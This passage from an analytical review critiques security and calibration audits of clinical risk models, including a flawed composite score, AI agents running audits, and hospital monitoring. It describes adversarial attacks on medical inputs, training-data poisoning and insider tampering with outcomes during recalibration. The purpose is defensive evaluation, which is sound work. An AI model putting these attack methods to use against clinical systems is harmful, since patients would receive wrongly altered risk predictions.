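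This limits how large the ECE can be. If 10% of patients die and the predictions also average 10%, the overestimates cannot average more than 0.10 per patient, because that is all the risk the model predicted. The underestimates cannot average more than 0.10 either, because only 10% of patients died, so the ECE is at most 0.20. An ECE of 0.335 with a correct average prediction would require a death rate of at least 17% and predictions that were wrong for nearly everyone.

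Class weighting is a likely explanation. When an event is rare, developers often give the rare cases more weight during fitting so that both outcomes count equally. With a death rate of 10%, this multiplies the predicted odds by about nine, so a patient whose true risk is 10% gets a prediction of 50%. If the model has an AUROC of 0.75 and its scores are roughly normally distributed among survivors and among patients who died, the ECE is about 0.32, close to the reported value.

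In *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022) tested a related technique on data from 3,369 premenopausal women with ovarian tumours. They fitted logistic regressions to the original training data, in which 19% of tumours were malignant, and to versions balanced by discarding benign cases, duplicating malignant ones or generating artificial malignant ones. Balancing these data should raise the predicted log-odds by about 1.44. On the test set, the calibration intercept was 0.06 without balancing and between −1.32 and −1.50 with it, so the balanced models overestimated risk by about the expected amount. The AUROC stayed between 0.79 and 0.80. At thresholds of 30% or more, the balanced models had a negative net benefit, which means that treating nobody would have been better than using them.

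Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026), in *Tipping the Balance*, repeated the comparison with several types of model on ten clinical datasets with 605,842 patients. One of the datasets covered deaths in intensive care. Balancing did not improve the AUROC and generally made calibration worse. Neither group tested class weights, although Andersen and colleagues list them among the common corrections. For a logistic regression, giving each death nine times the weight has practically the same effect as entering it nine times in the data.

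Eniolade says only that the model used scikit-learn's default regularization, which does not settle the question. The repository includes a training script for the intensive-care models, which readers can check for the `class_weight` option. An error in the ECE calculation is less likely, since the same procedure gave the random forest an ECE of 0.021.

If class weighting is the cause, the model is dangerous to use as it stands but easy to repair. A predicted risk of 10% would correspond to a true risk of about 1.2%, so a hospital with a 10% threshold would treat almost everyone. Subtracting 2.2 from each patient's log-odds would correct most of the error. If the logistic regression then matched the random forest's calibration score and kept its own other scores, its total would be about 70.6 and its verdict would be CONDITIONAL. Its boundary score would probably change as well, because the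 walk stops at a predicted risk of 50%, and recalibration would move that point away from most patients.

Eniolade credits Platt scaling with reducing ECE from 0.335 to 0.021, but the first value comes from a logistic regression without Platt scaling and the second from a random forest with it. Measuring the benefit would require comparing the same model before and after Platt scaling.

### A suspiciously strong attack on vital signs

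The FGSM results for intensive care raise a different doubt. A budget of 0.05 standard deviations is tiny. If heart rate has a standard deviation of 18 beats per minute, the attack can change it by at most 0.9 beats per minute. Yet the logistic regression's AUROC fell by 0.233 and the random forest's by 0.676. The forest's AUROC under attack was therefore at most 0.324, well below the 0.5 expected from random guessing.

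A rough calculation gives an upper limit on how far the attack should lower the logistic regression's AUROC. We assume the eight features are independent and each has a standard deviation of 1. The attack does the most damage when all the weights have the same size, w. It then narrows the gap in score between a patient who died and one who survived by 2 × 0.05 × 8w = 0.8w. These gaps have a standard deviation of 4w, so the attack shifts them by 0.2 standard deviations. If the gaps are normally distributed, this lowers the AUROC by at most 0.08, whatever its starting value. The reported fall is almost three times as large.

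Some of the excess may be due to chance, because the test used only 100 of the 12,395 test records. With a 10% death rate, that sample would include about ten deaths, so an AUROC of 0.75 would have a standard error of about 0.09. Correlated features, such as systolic and diastolic blood pressure, could also raise the limit somewhat.

Recording errors left in MIMIC-IV could have a much larger effect by inflating the standard deviations. In the earlier example, a mistyped temperature raises the change allowed by a budget of 0.05 from 0.035 °C to about 0.5 °C. If something similar happened here, the attack was far stronger than its ε suggests. Reporting the budget in clinical units would show whether this happened.

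### A privacy test that almost every model passes

All six models have a membership inference score of at least 0.965, so the attack was right at most 51.8% of the time. The test instructions suggest that this is because the "non-members" were themselves training samples. Under those instructions, 80% of the training data goes into a pool for the shadow models and the other 20% serves as non-members. Eniolade trained the breast cancer models on 455 samples, and 20% of 455 is 91. This matches the roughly 91 non-members mentioned in the preprint, whereas the test set has 114 samples.

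But the target model had seen those 91 samples during training. Unless Eniolade actually fitted the target models to a smaller set, the "non-members" were also members, and no attack could do much better than guessing at telling the two groups apart, even if the model had memorized every patient. Nearly all of the 25 points for privacy would then be automatic. Using the held-out test records as non-members would fix this.

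Even with the right records, a weak attack can make a model look private. *Boundary-targeted Membership Inference Attacks on Safety Classifiers* gives a recent example.

In that 2026 paper, a simple attack on two language models fine-tuned to screen for depression had an AUROC of 0.51, barely above guessing. A stronger attack called LiRA, which scores each record using reference models trained with and without it, reached 0.61 on the smaller model and 0.65 on the larger. With false alarms limited to 1% of records outside the training set, LiRA identified 7.7% of the larger model's training records, compared with 1.0% for the simple attack. An attack's average accuracy can therefore be near 50% even when it identifies a minority of patients fairly reliably.

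### Bad models that can earn a good total

The SPS formula also has faults that do not depend on the data. The figures in this subsection were recalculated from the formula and do not appear in the preprint.

Eniolade writes that a model whose AUROC collapses from 1.0 to 0.5 gets an FGSM score near 0. According to the formula, it gets 0.5. The breast cancer random forest is a real example, because its AUROC fell from above 0.99 to about 0.52 and it scored 0.521. With perfect scores on the other three tests, a model that the attack reduces to guessing would have a total of

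17.5 + 25 + 20 + 20 = 82.5,

which earns PRODUCTION. The AUROC could even fall to 0.43 before the total dropped below 80. A model whose ranking is completely reversed could still reach exactly 65, the minimum for CONDITIONAL.

Poor calibration does not rule out the top verdict either. A model that scores 0 on calibration and perfectly on everything else totals exactly 80, which is enough for PRODUCTION. The calibration score is 0 whether the ECE is 0.09 or 0.335. The intensive-care logistic regression could therefore have earned PRODUCTION despite its severe miscalibration by doing better on the other tests.

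Measuring only the fall in AUROC also favours models whose AUROC was low to begin with. If one model's AUROC falls from 0.75 to 0.50 and another's from 1.00 to 0.70, the first has the higher FGSM score (0.75 versus 0.70). But under attack the first model does no better than chance, while the second still ranks most pairs of patients correctly.

The extreme case is a model that ignores its inputs and gives every patient the average risk. Its AUROC is 0.5 before and after the attack, so it has a perfect FGSM score. An attacker cannot infer membership from its outputs, which are all identical, and no boundary walk ever changes its prediction. Its ECE is close to zero because the predicted risk matches the actual average. On the intensive-care data, its total would be about 99, far above all three real models. On the breast cancer data, chance differences between the training and test sets would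 lower its calibration score, but with a random split its total would still average about 91, roughly level with the XGBoost model. It would be useless to a doctor but still score well, because no component of the SPS measures how well a model predicts.

### Where the weights come from

Eniolade took the weights and thresholds from a companion preprint of June 2026, also by a single author. According to that preprint, they were derived with clinical informatics practitioners, regulatory specialists and researchers in adversarial machine learning. Eniolade does not retest them in the audit, and notes that the companion preprint has had no independent peer review and that other researchers still need to validate the score.

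The exact weights matter less than the faults above. If all four components counted equally, the six models' totals, in table order, would be 64.8, 73.0, 88.2, 49.1, 62.2 and 72.2. Every verdict would stay the same, although the breast cancer logistic regression would fall only 0.2 points short of CONDITIONAL.

A hospital that sees a Security Posture Score also needs to know which version it is. MichaelEnny's *healthsec-mcp* describes another tool from the GitHub account that hosts the audit. The tool calculates a score with the same name from nine inputs, including the worst fall in AUROC, access controls, the completeness of audit logs and compliance with health data standards. Calibration and membership inference are not among them. A score of 79 from this tool would therefore not mean the same thing as a 79 from the audit. According to the documentation, the tool's boundary attack also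 does not reproduce its own reference results.

### Having AI agents run the audit

The preprint's main experiment tested whether AI agents could do the audit without help. Each agent received a model file, a dataset and written instructions, and could work only by running commands in an isolated computer environment. It had up to 40 turns to write the code, run the four tests and save a report. Eniolade ran three language models three times on each of the six clinical models, for 54 runs in all.

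| AI agent | Runs completed | Average turns | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18 of 18 | 4.7 | $12 |
| GPT-4.1 | 18 of 18 | 10.4 | $8 |
| GPT-4o | 11 of 18 | 16.9 | $27 |

A run counted as complete if the total was within 5 points of Eniolade's reference value and each component was within 0.10. Claude Sonnet 4.6's total was never more than 0.88 points from the reference. Of GPT-4o's seven failures, five ended without a report and one with an empty file. In the seventh, the agent calculated all four components correctly but combined them into a total of 34.84 instead of 56.84. With only 18 runs, GPT-4o's true completion rate could plausibly be from 39% to 80%. The version tested dated from November 2024, so its failures are weak evidence about newer agents.

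The instructions supplied the formula, pseudocode for each attack and nearly every setting, including ε and the number of bins. The experiment therefore tested whether agents could follow a specification and finish the job, not whether they could choose suitable attacks or recognize a flawed one. Eniolade says a harder version would leave those choices to the agent.

Comparing answers with the reference values cannot reveal a fault in the specification, because an agent that follows a faulty instruction gets the same faulty answer as the reference solution. An agent that noticed the problem with the non-members and used the real test records instead might have lost marks. The logs contain only the final report and totals for each run, so nobody can tell whether any agent noticed. Claude's identical results across repeated runs are also weaker evidence than they seem, because it chose the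 same random seed as the reference solution every time.

The marking was lenient in places. Eniolade points out that an agent could have reported 0.104 instead of 0.004 as the FGSM score for the breast cancer logistic regression and still passed. The 5-point tolerance on the total is also wide enough to change a verdict. The intensive-care XGBoost model has a total of 77.7, so an agent could have reported 82 and stayed within the tolerance, but the model would have moved from CONDITIONAL to PRODUCTION.

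Speed and low cost are still advantages. Claude Sonnet 4.6 took about 25 minutes for all six audits, and Eniolade suggests that small hospitals without a specialist could run such tests themselves. But each new clinical model needs its own version of the task. Someone has to set a sensible budget for each feature, pick the right records for the privacy test and check the units. In these audits, those steps went wrong or remain in doubt.

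### An agent that chooses its own tests

*An autonomous agent for auditing and improving the reliability of clinical AI* (Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) presents ModelAuditor, an earlier system that gave an AI agent some of these decisions. ModelAuditor audits models that classify medical images. It first asks the user where and how the hospital will use the model. Two agents then debate which performance measures to use and which image changes to test, drawing on published guidelines and a ready-made catalogue of changes. In one debate, an agent proposed testing heavy image compression. The other objected that the user had described the images as similar in quality, and they settled on mild compression.

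Kuhn and Buettner tried ModelAuditor on a prize-winning melanoma classifier, specifying that rural clinics would use the classifier with smartphone cameras. ModelAuditor selected lighting, zoom and compression, among other things, to vary. A modest change in brightness lowered the classifier's sensitivity from 0.59 to 0.47. Its ECE was 0.11, and its predictions were overconfident. On photographs from a separate collection, with uneven lighting and off-centre lesions, the AUROC fell by more than 15%. This supports the general warning, but the new photographs differed from the training images in too many ways to confirm each predicted cause.

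Kuhn and Buettner also retrained models for three kinds of medical image with the alterations the agent recommended. They report that this recovered 15% to 25% of the performance lost in new settings, more than a standard set of alterations did. An audit took less than ten minutes and cost under $0.50. ModelAuditor imitates ordinary variation between clinics but does not search for the most damaging change the way FGSM does, so a hospital concerned about deliberate manipulation would need both kinds of test.

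The audit's written conclusions also need checking. The report on the melanoma classifier warned that the model would miss one in three melanomas under typical clinic lighting, but a sensitivity of 0.47 means it would miss more than half.

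## From audit results to a decision about deployment

Besides accepting or rejecting a model it has audited, a hospital can recalibrate the model, control who edits the inputs, ask doctors to review some of the predictions, or look for another model. The right choice depends on which test the model failed and whether the hospital can repair the fault.

### What each pattern of results warrants

| Audit result | Reasonable response |
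|---|---|
| Good ranking, poor calibration | Recalibrate on local patients, then validate on different ones |
| Good ranking and calibration, but plausible input changes flip decisions | Check inputs, restrict access, add human review or choose another model |
| Poor calibration and fragile decisions | Withhold the model |
| Weak ranking on unaltered records | Withhold the model |
| Good results on every test | Run the model silently on local patients, then deploy it with monitoring |

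Poor calibration is the easiest fault to repair, because Platt scaling has only two numbers to estimate. The hospital should estimate them from its own patients, since a correction fitted elsewhere may not suit them, and it needs enough patients to do so. If only the intercept needs correcting, its standard error is about

1 / √(Σ p(1 − p)),

where p is each patient's corrected risk. For 1,000 patients with risks near 10%, this is 1/√90, or 0.105, so a corrected risk of 10% could really be anywhere from about 8% to 12%. With 200 patients, the range is 6.5% to 15%, which is too wide if the decision threshold is 10%.

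The new validation has to use other patients, preferably more recent ones, to avoid the optimism in ADNEX's recalibrated ECE.

Fragility is harder to repair than miscalibration, because recalibration leaves the ranking as easy to attack as before. The hospital can protect the inputs instead. A program can reject records that break a rule, such as those with a diastolic pressure above the systolic, and a digital signature from the laboratory can reveal later changes to a result. Neither check catches a plausible false value entered at the start.

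Chang and colleagues point out that doctors and nurses usually cannot see inside a model but can query it and control the data. A limit on repeated queries would slow down anyone searching for a change to the data that alters the prediction, but it would not stop a doctor who already knows that adding a certain diagnosis raises the predicted risk.

Human review can focus on patients near the threshold. If an attack can shift the log-odds by at most 0.25, as in the earlier example, it can move a patient across a 10% threshold only if the altered prediction is between about 8% and 12.5%. A doctor could check only these patients, using information that the attacker could not change, such as a repeated measurement. Bakumenko and colleagues suggest a related rule, that the system defer to a clinician when its uncertainty is too high, but this would miss an attack that makes a wrong prediction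 look confident.

If these controls cost too much, the hospital can look for a model that relies on a few strong predictors instead of many weak ones.

A model that fails both the calibration and robustness tests should not be deployed. A hospital could recalibrate it and protect its inputs, but patients would then depend on two untested repairs. Weak ranking is even harder to fix, because recalibration keeps the patients in the same order. Whether the ranking is too weak depends on the decision threshold and on what doctors would do without the model, and net benefit can be used to compare the two options at that threshold.

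If the audit took place elsewhere, a model that did well on every test still has not been tested on the hospital's own patients. The hospital can do this with a silent run, in which the model makes predictions for current patients but doctors do not see the predictions. The hospital can then compare the predictions with outcomes that the model did not influence.

### Separate minimums or a single score

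A hospital could instead combine the test results into a single score, as Eniolade's Security Posture Score (SPS) does. A hospital board can understand a single score without knowing what ECE is, and a purchaser can use it to compare twenty products. It also fixes the weight of each property in advance, whereas a committee that weighs the results informally may change its priorities from one model to the next.

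A good result on one test can make up for a failure on another, even when it does nothing for the patients the failure harms. Strong privacy does not help a woman whose predicted risk of cancer is 2% when it should be 12%. Under the SPS, a model can get the top verdict with a calibration score of zero.

Separate minimum requirements prevent this. For example, a hospital with a 10% threshold might require a model to meet all of these conditions:

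- a higher net benefit than treating everyone or no one
- a ratio of observed to expected events (O:E) between 0.8 and 1.25
- no more than 2% of treatment decisions changing when the inputs vary within measurement error

These limits are invented, and each hospital would have to set its own by working out how many patients a given error would harm. The first condition also excludes a model that ignores its inputs, even though such a model would score highly on the SPS.

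If a minimum requirement caps the O:E ratio at 1.25, a model with a ratio of 1.24 passes and one with 1.26 fails, though the difference hardly matters. A good model can also fail by chance. If it has a 95% chance of passing each of four independent tests, it has only an 81% chance of passing all four.

A third verdict, "not enough data", reduces both problems. The model passes if the whole confidence interval is within the limits and fails if the whole interval is outside them. Otherwise, the audit needs more patients. Suppose an audit finds exactly as many events as the model predicted. With 100 events among 1,000 patients, the 95% interval for the O:E ratio is about 0.83 to 1.20, so the model passes. With 20 events among 200 patients, the interval is 0.66 to 1.52, so the hospital should collect more data.

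A composite can still be useful after this stage, for ranking the models that have met every minimum.

### How likely is an attack?

How strict the robustness requirement should be depends partly on whether anyone is likely to tamper with the data. In the best-known case for concern, Finlayson and colleagues argued in 2019 that medical billing gives people a financial reason to deceive a model. Healthcare fraud is common. Chang and colleagues cite a US prosecution of 193 people, including 76 doctors, nurse practitioners and other medical professionals, over schemes that caused $1.6 billion in losses. They suggest that insurers and similar organizations may have the strongest financial motive.

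*The Ontological Attack Surface*, a 2026 preprint, argues that because diagnosis codes already differ from patients' real conditions, an attacker can push the existing errors in a useful direction without calculating a gradient. In 275 hospital admissions from MIMIC-IV, 31.2% of the code assignments were unspecified. No attacker caused this, however, so the figure can also be used against this argument. The preprint reports a false-positive rate of at least 25.8% under any scoring method, so a hospital that checked codes for tampering might face many false alarms.

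Small changes may also build up over time. *Red-Teaming the Feedback Loop* (2026) describes a simulation of 1,000 artificial primary-care patients in which the output of an administrative AI system fed back into later records. A 1% change repeated over 100 cycles raised the total error to 2.94, compared with 0.31 from accidental drift and 0.39 from a single 10% change without feedback.

However, if the repeated changes simply add up, they total ten times the single change, so the comparison does not separate the effect of feedback from the effect of a larger attack. The result still matters for an audit based on FGSM, because FGSM tests one change to one record and would not detect effects that accumulate over repeated changes.

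An attacker can also corrupt the training data. *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* (Abtahi, 2026) reviews 41 security studies and concludes that 100 to 500 poisoned samples can compromise a healthcare model. Success depends on the number of poisoned samples, not their share of the data, so 250 altered images might suffice in a collection of a million. Abtahi also estimates that hospitals would often need 6 to 12 months to notice an attack. The paper's eight attack scenarios are projections, and Abtahi has only low or medium confidence in each.

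None of this evidence comes from a documented attack on a clinical prediction model in routine use. The fraud prosecution is evidence of motive, and the other results come from experiments, simulations and scenarios. *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration, describes real incidents, including the WannaCry ransomware and a 2020 attack that forced a German hospital to divert patients. Those attacks disrupted care by making systems unavailable, which is easier than subtly changing a prediction. The lack of a known attack on a prediction model is only weak reassurance, because a successful alteration would look like an ordinary wrong prediction.

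Other researchers worry more about problems that arise without an attacker. The robustness checks that Bakumenko and colleagues recommend, for instance, all concern such problems, including missing data and a move to another hospital. These problems have already affected real models. Epic's first sepsis model ranked patients poorly in external studies, and ADNEX underestimated the risks of more recent patients.

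Nobody in this dispute has measured how many patients are harmed by miscalibration or by attacks, but an invented example shows that the comparison depends on how many records attackers alter. Suppose a hospital uses a model for 10,000 patients a year. Miscalibration puts 300 of them on the wrong side of the threshold, and an attack could change the decisions for 600 if someone altered every record. Attackers who picked records at random would have to alter half of them to affect as many patients as miscalibration does. If they altered one record in 1,000, they would change fewer than one decision a year.

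But attackers need not pick patients at random. A fraudulent biller would choose patients whose predictions are easy to flip, and 300 such patients are only 3% of the total. An intruder in the hospital's computer systems might change thousands of records at once. The FDA similarly notes that a software fault may seem acceptable if users trigger it only occasionally, but an attacker could find it and trigger it continuously.

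### What FGSM is worth on each view

FGSM is a quick first test of vulnerability to attackers, and a bad result is a reason to find out who can edit the inputs. But FGSM assumes an unusually well-informed attacker and doesn't cover other attacks, such as adding a diagnosis or poisoning the training data. A more realistic test would use only what a particular attacker can see and edit, and push every prediction in the direction that benefits that attacker.

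FGSM with budgets based on measurement error can rule out harm from ordinary errors, but only for a logistic regression. If the attack changes a decision, adding random noise to the inputs gives a better estimate of how often real errors would change it.

FGSM cannot test what happens when a value is missing or when the model moves to another hospital. For that, an auditor has to delete values and see how the predictions change, and test the model on later patients or at another site. On present evidence, these tests deserve priority over FGSM. FGSM needs only one gradient per patient, so computing time is rarely a reason to leave it out, but a good FGSM result should never replace external validation.

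### What regulators and reporting standards ask for

FDA has no final guidance on what evidence companies should submit for AI-enabled medical devices. In January 2025, it published a draft, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), labelled "Not for implementation". An earlier FDA agenda listed the final version as a lower priority. On 1 October 2026, the agency moved it to its top priorities for the next 12 months, according to Taylor's *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (2026). Until FDA finalizes the draft, manufacturers cannot treat it as a settled standard, including for calibration.

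The cybersecurity guidance, dated February 2026, is final but not binding. It recommends threat modelling, penetration testing, and tests with malformed or unexpected inputs, including fuzz testing, which feeds a program large numbers of strange inputs to see whether it fails. The software can process a record altered by FGSM as normal input, so a device could pass a fuzz test and still give an attacker the prediction they want. The list of recommended tests does not mention adversarial perturbations, although a manufacturer could include them as a form of misuse.

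The FDA also asks manufacturers to state who did the testing and how independent the testers were from the developers. A hospital could ask for the same information before buying a model.

US law goes further for "cyber devices", which contain software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to cyber threats. Their manufacturers must plan how to find and fix vulnerabilities after sale. But some clinical prediction models may not legally be devices. Legal 500's *What Investors Should Be Asking Before They Fund An AI-Enabled Medtech Company* (2026) notes that FDA issued separate guidance in January 2026 on when decision-support software does not count as a device.

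The regulation of models that hospitals build for their own use is also in dispute. According to RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*, the former FDA commissioner Scott Gottlieb wants Congress to write specific rules for models that academic medical centres develop and use. He opposes both regulating them as commercial devices and leaving them unregulated.

The EU's AI Act deals with adversarial attacks more directly. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to have appropriate levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, the developer must take measures against data poisoning and inputs designed to make a model err. The article does not mention calibration, and it leaves the developer to justify which levels are appropriate.

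Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* reports that the EU has postponed these duties from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, including medical devices. Manufacturers will have to meet them alongside the existing device regulations. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* gives an earlier date, 2 December 2027, for systems that are high-risk because of how people use them. The Act lists emergency patient triage among these uses, so a hospital needs to know which category its model belongs to.

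Research standards, by contrast, concentrate on calibration. Under TRIPOD+AI, a 2024 checklist for papers about clinical prediction models, researchers should report how they evaluated performance, including calibration. Reviewers use PROBAST+AI, from 2025, to judge whether a study evaluated its model properly, including its calibration. Neither requires an adversarial test. Both apply to research studies, so neither authorizes a hospital to use a model.

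Article 15, FDA's list of cybersecurity tests and the two research standards set no maximum ECE or minimum performance under attack. This is consistent with Abtahi's observation that regulators rarely require adversarial testing. A hospital that wants numerical limits has to choose them itself.

### Monitoring after deployment

A model that passes an audit can become unreliable when the hospital changes its equipment, treatments or mix of patients. Bakumenko and colleagues recommend preparing for this before deployment by recording each patient's inputs, prediction and eventual outcome. The hospital can then track calibration and check whether new patients differ from those in the training data.

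Some checks do not require outcomes. Every week, a program can check whether the share of missing values, the average of each input and the number of patients above the threshold have changed from their usual levels. If a laboratory starts reporting a blood test in different units, these figures should change within days, whereas a cancer model's predictions may take years to confirm.

Once outcomes are available, the hospital can recalculate the O:E ratio, the calibration intercept and slope, the AUROC and the net benefit, and redraw the calibration plot. The number of patients it needs depends on the size of the problem it wants to detect. If the average predicted risk is p and the true average risk is q, the hospital needs about

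n = [(1.96√(p(1 − p)) + 0.84√(q(1 − q))) / (q − p)]²

patients for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. The table gives the results for an average predicted risk of 10%.

| True O:E ratio | Patients needed | Time at 300 patients a month |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 7,200 | 2 years |
| 1.2 | 1,850 | 6 months |
| 1.5 | 320 | 1 month |

The calculation assumes that all patients have the same risk, so checking a model that separates high-risk from low-risk patients well takes somewhat fewer patients. The number of events matters more than the number of patients. If the average predicted risk were 1%, detecting a ratio of 1.2 would take about 20,500 patients, but the hospital would see between 200 and 250 events in both cases. A hospital that wants to detect errors of this size could therefore schedule a full check after every 200 to 250 events instead of on a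 fixed date.

Detecting an error takes longer in small groups. If one in five patients belongs to a particular group, detecting a ratio of 1.2 in that group would take this hospital about two and a half years. The hospital could share results with others that use the same model, but only if the error is likely to be similar at each.

Frequent checks also produce false alarms. If a hospital tests each month's patients separately, and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 46%. Reducing the chance per test to 0.4% would cut the yearly chance to about 5%, but real problems would take longer to detect.

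Treatment can trigger an alarm even when the model is correct, because it changes the outcomes. Suppose the model correctly predicts a 20% risk for each of 1,000 patients, and doctors treat them all with a drug that halves the risk. Then 100 patients have the event instead of 200, so the O:E ratio is 0.5 and the model seems to overestimate risk. If the hospital recalibrated it, similar patients would get a predicted risk of 10%. With a treatment threshold of 15%, doctors would not treat them, and their risk would be 20% again. The hospital should therefore check whether treatment explains the gap before refitting the model. The silent run is a useful comparison because the model could not have influenced those patients' treatment.

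Adversarial tests follow a different schedule. A given attack shifts a logistic regression's log-odds by the same amount every year unless someone changes the model's weights. The hospital needs to repeat the test when it retrains or recalibrates the model, adds an input, or gives new people or systems access to the data. It should also recount the patients near the threshold if the patient population changes. For cybersecurity testing in general, the FDA recommends regular intervals that reflect the risk, such as once a year.

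Recalibration can give an attacker a way to distort a model's predictions. Suppose a hospital refits the intercept using 1,000 patients, of whom 100 had the event. An insider who changed 50 of those 100 outcomes to "no event" would roughly halve the low predicted risks, and the model would look well calibrated against the false outcomes. Before refitting, the hospital can check a sample of outcomes against a record that the insider cannot edit, such as a death registry.
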